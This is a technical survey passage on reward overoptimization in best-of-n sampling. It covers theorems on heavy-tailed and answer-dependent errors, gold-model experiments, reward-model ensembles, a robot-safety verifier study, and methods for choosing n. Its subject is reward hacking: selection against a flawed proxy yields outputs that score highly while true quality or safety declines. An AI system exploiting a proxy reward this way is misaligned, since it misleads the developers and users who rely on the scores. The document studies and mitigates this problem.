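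True reward can also keep rising throughout the tested range of n even when, by the theorem, it must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with uniformly distributed true reward, drawing 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With t-distributed errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, true reward peaked and then fell at all six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, it kept rising. The advantage over a random answer shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

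Gui and colleagues also show that if any kind of error affects only the top share δ of scores, it changes average true reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the reward's full range. For an error in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1.6% at n = 16, 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. A true-reward curve that rises up to n = 64 is therefore weak evidence about true reward at n = 1,000.

### Why another theorem finds no severe collapse

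Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour for a certain class of heavy-tailed rewards. They study different distributions and quantities from those in Kwa and colleagues' experiment, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, although they seem to.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers sub-Weibull rewards, which satisfy

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

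for some positive K and θ. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential one has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The lognormal, Student's t and Lévy distributions have tails too heavy for any θ, so none of the heavy-tailed errors in the synthetic test falls in this class. (The terms invite confusion. "Sub-exponential" in the paper by Zhang and colleagues means a tail no heavier than an exponential, while "subexponential" in *Catastrophic Goodhart* names a class of heavy tails.)

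The classes overlap. An error whose tail shrinks like exp(−√x) is both sub-Weibull with θ = 1/2 and heavy-tailed in the sense of Kwa and colleagues. For this error, Zhang and colleagues show that the proxy gain grows no faster than about (ln n)², while Gui and colleagues show that true reward returns to its starting level. Both results are correct, since the first limits the proxy score but does not limit true reward.

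Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy score, so only the ranking of the answers matters. Replacing every score with its rank among the model's answers would bound the proxy without changing which answers are selected, so true reward would rise or fall exactly as before. Knowing that the proxy is bounded, or seeing a histogram of its scores, is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether true reward will fall.

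When scores are heavy-tailed, training can increase the proxy reward without limit at almost no KL divergence. The bound of Zhang and colleagues rules this out for best-of-n, but best-of-n can still lose all its gains in true reward.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Independent noise can cancel the benefit of best-of-n, but it can't make best-of-n worse than a single random answer. If an answer's true reward were higher and its error stayed the same, its score would rise by the same amount, so it would be at least as likely to win. Better answers therefore win at least as often as worse ones, whatever the noise distribution. If true reward at some n is measurably lower than at n = 1, the errors must depend on the answers.

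Such a dependence can cause a fall even when the noise is Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other answers perfectly. At every level of quality the error averages zero. But a score of 4 almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because a true reward of 4 is so rare. Answers that score 2 have an average true reward of about 0.87, and answers that score 4 average only 0.29. (The paper gives the limit at extreme scores as 0. It is actually 1, since better answers within the middling group still score slightly higher, but the approach is very slow.)

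Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the size of Gaussian errors varies with true reward and is largest at one level, the highest scores come from answers at that level, even if it is a bad one. In simulations where the worst answers had the noisiest scores, true reward fell in four of six settings, and in the most severe case it dropped below that of random selection. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

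For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. For small n the means matter most, and for large n the standard deviations do. Accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

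n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by one point and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it is about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread can change n* by a factor of several hundred. Yano and colleagues stress that n* is a rough scale, not the exact n at which accuracy peaks. Comparing the standard deviations as a warning sign is more useful than using the formula to set n.

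The evidence so far points to dependent errors more than to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, but ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about two points above the chat model's average, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so best-of-n would effectively never draw it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but two models are a small sample, and an ordinary search could miss rare extremes.

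If the errors are light-tailed, independent noise can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that high-error answers have features that lower true reward. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call extremal Goodhart. Strong selection favours answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

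### The hacking threshold and the single-peak theorem

Let f(n) be average true reward under best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any method with a setting that raises both proxy reward and KL divergence. Hacking occurs if true reward at some value of the setting is higher than at every larger value. The hacking threshold is the value at the peak, so for best-of-n it is the n with the highest average true reward, provided that every larger n does worse. (The printed definition takes the largest value with this property, but on a curve that keeps falling, every value past the peak has it too. The paper's own calculations use the peak.)

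Khalaf and colleagues then state a theorem that would make the threshold easy to find. For any bounded, non-negative true reward, it says, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They sort the possible curves into four regimes, using the slope of true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores:

| Regime | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | Predicted curve as n grows |
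|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | rises |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | negative | positive | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | falls |

They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but even as stated it doesn't make hacking inevitable, since it allows steady improvement.

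The theorem is also false in this generality. Let u be an answer's proxy quantile, as in the KL derivation, and suppose that its true reward is

r(u) = u − 1.85u² + 0.952u³

This is bounded and never negative between 0 and 1. With the selected answer's density from the same derivation, n·u^(n−1), average true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1) − 1.85n/(n+2) + 0.952n/(n+3)

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 64 | 1,000 |
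|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) | 0.1213 | 0.1225 | 0.1160 | 0.0984 | 0.1000 | 0.1018 |

True reward rises from n = 1 to n = 2, falls until n = 18, and then rises toward 0.102. The slope of r is 1 at the lowest scores and 0.156 at the highest, which puts the example in the "monotonic improvement" regime, even though true reward at every n above 2 is lower than for a single random answer.

The proof by Khalaf and colleagues misapplies a theorem of Samuel Karlin about sign changes. The theorem limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution varies within a family. In the proof, the function itself also changes with n, so the theorem doesn't apply.

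Gui and colleagues give a condition under which the conclusion holds. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy quantile u. If Q has a single peak, so does f. More generally, f never has more turning points than Q. In the counterexample, Q rises until the 38th percentile, falls until the 91st and then rises again, and f also has two turning points.

The proof for a single peak is short. It starts from the effect of one extra sample, written here for a smooth Q:

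f(n+1) − f(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) · Q′(u) du

1. An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current best. The factor u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below u and the new sample above it.
2. Suppose Q rises up to a quantile v and falls after it. The part of the integral below v is then a gain, and the part above v is a loss.
3. Increasing n by one multiplies the factor at each u by u. Everything below v shrinks at least as much as the factor at v, and everything above v shrinks less.
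4. The losses therefore become larger relative to the gains as n grows. Once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will help.

This condition holds in one of Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic tests. They set the proxy equal to true reward for most answers and reversed the relationship above a cut-off near the top, so Q has a single peak at the cut-off. HedgeTune, their method for finding the hacking threshold, relies on there being only one turning point.

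Even when Q has a single peak, the slopes at its two ends don't reliably identify the regime. For Q(u) = u(1 − u), no whole number of samples beats n = 1, even though the slopes are positive and then negative, which should mean an initial improvement. The formula for f peaks at n = √2, between the first two whole numbers. f(1) and f(2) are both 1/6, and f(3) is 0.15.

A better test of whether true reward rises from n = 1 to n = 2 is whether it correlates positively with proxy rank over all answers, because f(2) − f(1) is twice the covariance between them. For right-or-wrong tasks, Yano and colleagues show that this condition means a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. The slope of Q near the top still determines whether f rises or falls at very large n. At intermediate n, the direction depends on the whole curve of Q.

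Averaging over prompts can create extra turning points too. Suppose that on half of the prompts, which are easy, true reward is 6u(1 − u), so middle-ranked answers are best. On the other half, which are hard, it is u^100, so only answers at the very top of the ranking score well. Each group's Q has a single peak, but average true reward over all prompts falls from 0.51 at n = 2 to 0.21 near n = 30, then rises to 0.46 at n = 1,000. A developer whose test set mixes such prompts should therefore check the shape of Q separately for each group before assuming there is one hacking threshold.

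## Measuring true reward across values of n

In theory, true reward can rise, fall or do both as n grows, so the curve for a particular reward model has to be measured. This requires a true reward for each selected answer and, at n = 10,000, ten thousand answers to every prompt. Researchers have used a larger reward model instead of human judges to provide the true rewards, and have reduced the amount of sampling by using one pool of answers for every value of n.

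### A gold model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-model method in 2022:

1. Choose a large reward model and define its score as the true reward.
2. Generate pairs of answers, and label whichever has the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
4. Select answers with the proxy at many values of n, and look up the gold scores of the selected answers.

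Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences for OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated most of the answers. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They shifted all scores so the unoptimized model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

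This method measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far either departs from what people want. In one of the paper's examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The curve for one prompt can be this erratic, but the papers' curves are smooth because they average over many prompts.

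### One pool of answers for the whole curve

One way to estimate true reward at n = 1,000 is to draw 1,000 answers, keep the winner and repeat, but each data point then requires 1,000 new answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, describes a method that needs fewer answers. The method is to draw one pool of N answers to each prompt and average the outcome of best-of-n over every possible subset of n answers from the pool.

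Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let Rᵢ be the true reward of the i-th answer. This answer wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The average is therefore

estimate(n) = Σ Rᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a pool has four answers whose true rewards, in order of increasing proxy score, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

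| n | Weights on the four answers | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

The estimate is unbiased because every subset is a random sample of n answers. It becomes less precise as n approaches the pool size N, because the top answer in the pool has a weight of n/N. In a pool of 8,192, that weight is less than 1% at n = 64 and half at n = 4,096. Estimates at neighbouring values of n also share most of their answers, so their errors are correlated and a smooth curve can still be wrong. Only more prompts or a larger pool will reduce the error.

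Nakano and colleagues evaluated samples with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the preference data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to overestimate human preference at larger n, because strong enough selection overoptimizes the second model too. A developer who uses a second reward model as the "true" reward has the same problem, especially if both models learned from similar data.

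### The curves up to n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. With d = √KL, where KL comes from the best-of-n formula, the curves followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

The coefficient α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose this equation after trying several on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the new gold scores accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit alone, because they had settled on the equation before they saw the new data. (They needed a different equation for reinforcement learning.)

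Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were more robust. The effect of preference data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same data repeatedly didn't help much either. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. (Guessing at random gives 0.693.)

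Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the answers came from a 1.2-billion-parameter model or a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

### Converting the fit into a value of n

The peak of the fitted curve is where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero:

d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β)

One caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β), the distance at which the gold score peaks, as the maximum gold score. The n corresponding to d* satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = d*², where d*² is the KL divergence. For n above about 50, the solution is close to exp(d*² + 1).

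If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then d* = 2, the divergence is 4 nats, and n is about 147.

| n | d | Fitted gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients because n depends exponentially on the square of α/β. If α/β were 10% lower, the peak would be at n = 68, and if it were 10% higher, at n = 343. But the peak is also flat, so in this example n = 16 gives 90% of the maximum gold reward, and any n from 64 to 1,000 gives at least 95%. A developer can therefore locate the hacking threshold only roughly, but loses little true reward by missing it by a moderate amount.

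The equation summarizes the results within the range that the researchers tested. It can't hold indefinitely because it implies that gold reward eventually falls without limit, which is impossible if the gold scores have a lower bound.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, after reproducing the rise and fall in true reward with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tested values of n up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours. In many of the runs, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate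 disagreement among human labellers. Without this noise, they found the fall difficult to observe at the values of n they had enough compute to test.

Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy labels, gold reward still declined at large n under the mean, but not under the other two rules. At n = 12,500, all three rules achieved higher gold reward than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it.

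The 75% is less dramatic than it sounds, because with 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, an ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer on only about 58% of prompts. A high gold score also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a prompt asking for the airport closest to Seattle, the ensembles under the three rules chose answers that placed the same airport 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away.

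Coste and colleagues also found that a proxy's test loss didn't predict whether it would be overoptimized. Of the five proxies, the one with the highest loss showed no decline in true reward, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust. The five losses differed little, so the findings may be compatible, but a developer shouldn't rely on test loss to rank similar proxies by robustness.

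Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model selected the best of n answers, those from different pretraining runs scored the selected answers significantly lower than it had. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave higher scores than those from different runs, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors. At n = 16, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best answer more than half the time.

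Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs therefore did better. One comparison used Reddit post summarization, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and a larger reward model as judge. Best-of-n beat the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. These experiments stopped at n = 64, so they didn't test the large values of n where Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail.

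All the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the answers to requests for help contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches what the members' average preference would produce, including any bias they share.

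Suppose that true reward has a variance of 1, and that each proxy has an independent error with a variance of 2 and a shared error with a variance of 1. By the Gaussian formula for the real share of the proxy gain, 25% of the gain is real with one proxy. Averaging five proxies cuts the variance of the independent error to 0.4 and raises the real share to 42%. Adding more proxies cannot raise it above 50%.

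### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of true reward, they prove for a simplified model that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

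In this model, there is a large stock of possible answers with independent, normally distributed true rewards, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards. The bound combines a limit from the KL divergence with a limit from the data:

1. Let X be the true reward of the chosen answer minus the average. If the choice ignores reward, as under the reference model, the average of e^(tX) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every positive t.
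2. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. With f = tX, this gives t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t and choosing the best t, which is √(2·KL)/σ, gives gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).
4. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
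5. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. The gain can't exceed the expected maximum of that many normal rewards, and an argument like the one above limits this to σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come close. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers ranks all of them, and for large M and KL this achieves roughly σ√(2·min{KL, ln(p√(2M))}). Noisy labels don't change this limit.

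The theory doesn't predict reward hacking. In the construction that achieves the gain, an answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the data, so more optimization eventually stops raising true reward but never lowers it. The theory also leaves out how reward models generalize, for which p is only a crude substitute. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on a prompt whose answers never appeared in the training comparisons. The formula is best treated as a guess about the shape of the relationship, and that guess has to be tested.

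Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, estimated gold reward for n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) with the subset estimator, and recorded the highest gold reward on each curve. In a second version, they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting over the same answers. For each setting, they fitted straight lines to the peaks of ten proxies against √(ln M), ln M, √M and M in turn.

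For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. The peak clearly grows much more slowly than any ordinary power of the data. But ln M explained 99.0%, and it was a close competitor elsewhere too:

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | R² with √(ln M) | R² with ln M | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
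| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | noiseless | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.39 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

√(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish over this range of M, because between 600 and 300,000 a linear function of one explains 99.8% of the variation in the other.

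In the experiment, the number of prompts and training steps also grew with the number of comparisons. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and each update of the proxy used 600. The proxy with M = 600 was therefore trained on two prompts for one step, while the one with M = 300,000 was trained on 1,000 prompts for 500 steps. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that new comparisons matter more than extra steps, but neither study separates the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the variety of prompts.

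Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to ln(pM). For best-of-n, n is roughly exp(KL + 1), so the upper bound implies that the largest useful n grows in proportion to M, while the construction that compares every pair implies that it grows in proportion to √M. With ten times as much preference data, a developer could therefore try an n about three to ten times as large.

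The starting value can't come from the theory. For p = 1% and M = 300,000, the upper bound stops increasing at an n of about 16,000, but the guaranteed gain stops at about 20. Even the growth rate remains a prediction, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the n at which it occurs. The benefit of following that prediction is also modest. With the same p, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on true reward by only 17%.

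### Robot actions and a verifier with known errors

Best-of-n can also choose a robot's actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The 60 simulated tasks required the robot to handle objects safely, for example without touching a human hand. At each decision, the model proposed n short action sequences (n = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75), and a physics simulator, used as the verifier, scored each one for safety and progress.

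Here the researchers created the proxy's errors themselves, either by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They scored the chosen action again in the unaltered simulator to measure its true reward over the next five steps, and recorded whether the robot finished the whole task safely.

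| Selection | Verifier | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (n = 1) | none | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| best-of-75 | accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| best-of-75 | position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| best-of-75 | arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| best-of-75 | arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Over all 60 tasks, best-of-75 did no worse than a single sample even with a faulty verifier, although position noise removed almost all the benefit. Larger n did harm in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near people, when the verifier simulated an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out such groups after seeing the results, and each of these percentages is based on 50 episodes. With more repetitions, safe completion in this group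 still fell (from 77% to 64%), but the effect in another group became weaker.

Individual decisions show the hacking most clearly. Khattar and colleagues counted the selected actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe but that violated a constraint in the accurate simulator. The count rose from 17 at n = 5 to 50 at n = 75 with the weak arm, and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm. Filtering actions by the verifier's safety predictions can't prevent these errors, because the predictions themselves are wrong.

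They also tried soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the 75 candidates but favours higher scores. At the best of four settings for each dynamics error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and violations fell in both cases. With position noise, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No setting was best for every error, and with 600 episodes per setting, even the larger gains are only about one and a half standard errors. Reweighting the safety and progress scores helped in some groups but made results with the weak arm worse overall.

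Optimization pressure also adds up over a robot's episode, as it does in blockwise best-of-n. With n = 75 and up to 40 decisions, the KL bound for a whole episode is about 133 nats.

### Which features of the curves follow from the KL divergence

The KL bound gives a ceiling on true reward, and the rest of the curve depends on the proxy:

| Feature of the true-reward curve | What determines it |
|---|---|
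| Highest possible gain at a given n | KL divergence and the spread of true reward |
| Smaller gains from each doubling of n | largely KL divergence, which rises by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per doubling |
| Initial slope | how well proxy and true reward correlate |
| Position of the peak, if there is one | average true reward at each proxy rank |
| Decline below the starting level | errors that depend on the answer |

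The first term of Gao and colleagues' equation, αd, grows with the square root of KL, as does the ceiling σ√(2·KL). Because they scaled gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, α should not exceed √2, or about 1.41, unless the gold scores have heavy upper tails. If proxy and gold scores were jointly normal, α would be a little below √2 times their correlation. The example value of 0.8 would then imply a correlation of about 0.6. A developer can measure this correlation on a small set of answers without running best-of-n.

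The downward bend is a fact about the proxy. Gui and colleagues demonstrated this with a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, using correctness as the true reward. When an 8-billion-parameter reward model saw both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no significant fall by n = 256. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The KL formula gives the same value in both cases at every n. (The missing question may not be the cause. Replacing the question with a placeholder didn't produce a significant fall, so the change in input format may be responsible.)

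They also examined 13 reward models on five tasks with up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by proxy score were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one of them, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. In three others, accuracy was highest at n = 1. One of those three used a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

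This seems to conflict with the regular rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw, but they used much smaller proxies and took n up to 60,000. A pool of 32 answers can't show a fall that begins at n = 100. For tasks with right and wrong answers, predicting such a fall requires the separate score distributions that Yano and colleagues compare.

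## Choosing n and the selection rule for answers at run time

A developer needs a few hundred prompts and a few thousand true-reward labels to find the n at which true reward peaks. Instead of lowering n, the developer can change the rule that picks the answer, but most other rules have their own setting, and tuning it requires the same labels.

### A calibration procedure

1. Collect several hundred prompts like those that users send, and set a quarter of them aside. Use the sampling temperature and system prompt of the real product.
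2. Choose a source of true reward, such as human ratings, a stricter check or a larger reward model trained on different data.
3. Draw a pool of answers to each prompt and score them all with the proxy.
4. Measure average true reward at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If labels are cheap, label the whole pool and use the subset estimator. If they are expensive, split the pool into separate sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more answers, and label only the winner of each set.
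5. Resample the prompts with replacement about 1,000 times. Recompute the curve each time and record where it peaks. The middle 95% of these peaks is the uncertainty interval. (Resampling whole prompts matters because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.)
6. Set n at or below the lower end of the interval, unless this loses too much true reward.
7. Measure true reward at that n on the prompts set aside. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck, so its first estimate tends to be too high.
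8. Repeat the procedure after any change to the language model, the reward model, the sampling settings or the mix of prompts.

The grid should include n = 1. Khalaf and colleagues tested small trained reward models and found that with some of them, true reward fell as soon as n rose above 1, so a single random answer was best. With others, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at larger n. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve of true reward against n for each main type of prompt.

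### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that true reward depends on an answer's proxy quantile u as in a toy model by Khalaf and colleagues:

r(u) = u¹²(1 − u) / 0.0294

True reward is highest, at 1, for answers near the 92nd percentile of proxy score and falls to zero at the very top. Under best-of-n its average is

f(n) = n / ( 0.0294 · (n + 12)(n + 13) )

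A developer has 400 prompts and draws 127 answers to each, split into sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Labelling one answer per set requires seven labels per prompt, or 2,800 in all. Labelling every answer would require 50,800.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Each average has a standard error of 0.013 to 0.018. If the measurements matched these values exactly, the curve would peak at n = 16, but the average there would exceed the one at n = 8 by only about one standard error of the difference. The peak would fall at n = 16 in about 85% of resamples and at n = 8 in about 15%, so the interval would run from 8 to 16.

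The developer would choose n = 8. True reward peaks at 0.68 between n = 12 and n = 13, so n = 8 achieves 95% of the maximum with half as many samples as n = 16. Erring on the low side is sensible even when the curve is symmetrical. In this example, n = 6 and n = 26 have the same average true reward, 0.60, but n = 26 needs more than four times as many samples and shifts the output distribution by 2.3 nats instead of 0.96.

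### HedgeTune: solving for the peak

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the peak, solves for the n at which the derivative of average true reward is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. A small increase in n therefore shifts probability from answers below this quantile to answers above it. When n equals the solution, this shift has no net effect on true reward. In the worked example, the solution is √156, or about 12.5.

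To use HedgeTune, a developer converts proxy scores to quantiles, replaces the integral with a sum over labelled answers, finds the root numerically and rounds it to a whole number. The developer needs a proxy score and a true reward for each answer, but not the language model's probabilities.

In the toy model, HedgeTune found the exact peak. The evidence from real reward models is weaker, because Khalaf and colleagues point to ordinary hyperparameter search for their tests with trained proxies. A root-finder can also return the wrong turning point. In the earlier counterexample to the single-peak theorem, the equation has roots near 1.45, at the peak, and near 18, at the lowest point. HedgeTune saves little work for best-of-n, because the same labels are enough to plot the whole curve.

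### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a rule that only favours high scores. It draws n answers with proxy scores r₁ to rₙ and returns answer i with probability

exp(rᵢ/T) / ( exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(rₙ/T) )

T is a temperature. As T approaches zero the rule becomes best-of-n, and when T is very large it picks at random. (Khalaf and colleagues write the rule with λ = 1/T, so a larger λ means stronger selection.) For the four answers in Lambert's example, the probabilities are:

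| Proxy score | T = 0.05 | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98% | 63% | 32% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 5% | 20% |

With T fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponential tilting of the reference model as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. With T = 1 and n = 16, this bound is less than 0.02 nats. With T = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 samples, so the theorem is of little use when selection is strong.

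Unlike best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the scale of the scores, so it can select an answer with an extreme score almost every time. If 63 honest answers score between 0 and 1 and one hack scores 10, soft best-of-n with T = 1 returns the hack more than 99% of the time. Converting scores to quantiles prevents this, but may work no better than lowering n. With T = 0.1 on quantile scores and a large n, the selected answer is at the 90th percentile on average and is in the top 1% about 9.5% of the time. Best-of-9 has the same average percentile and selects from the top 1% about 8.6% of the time.

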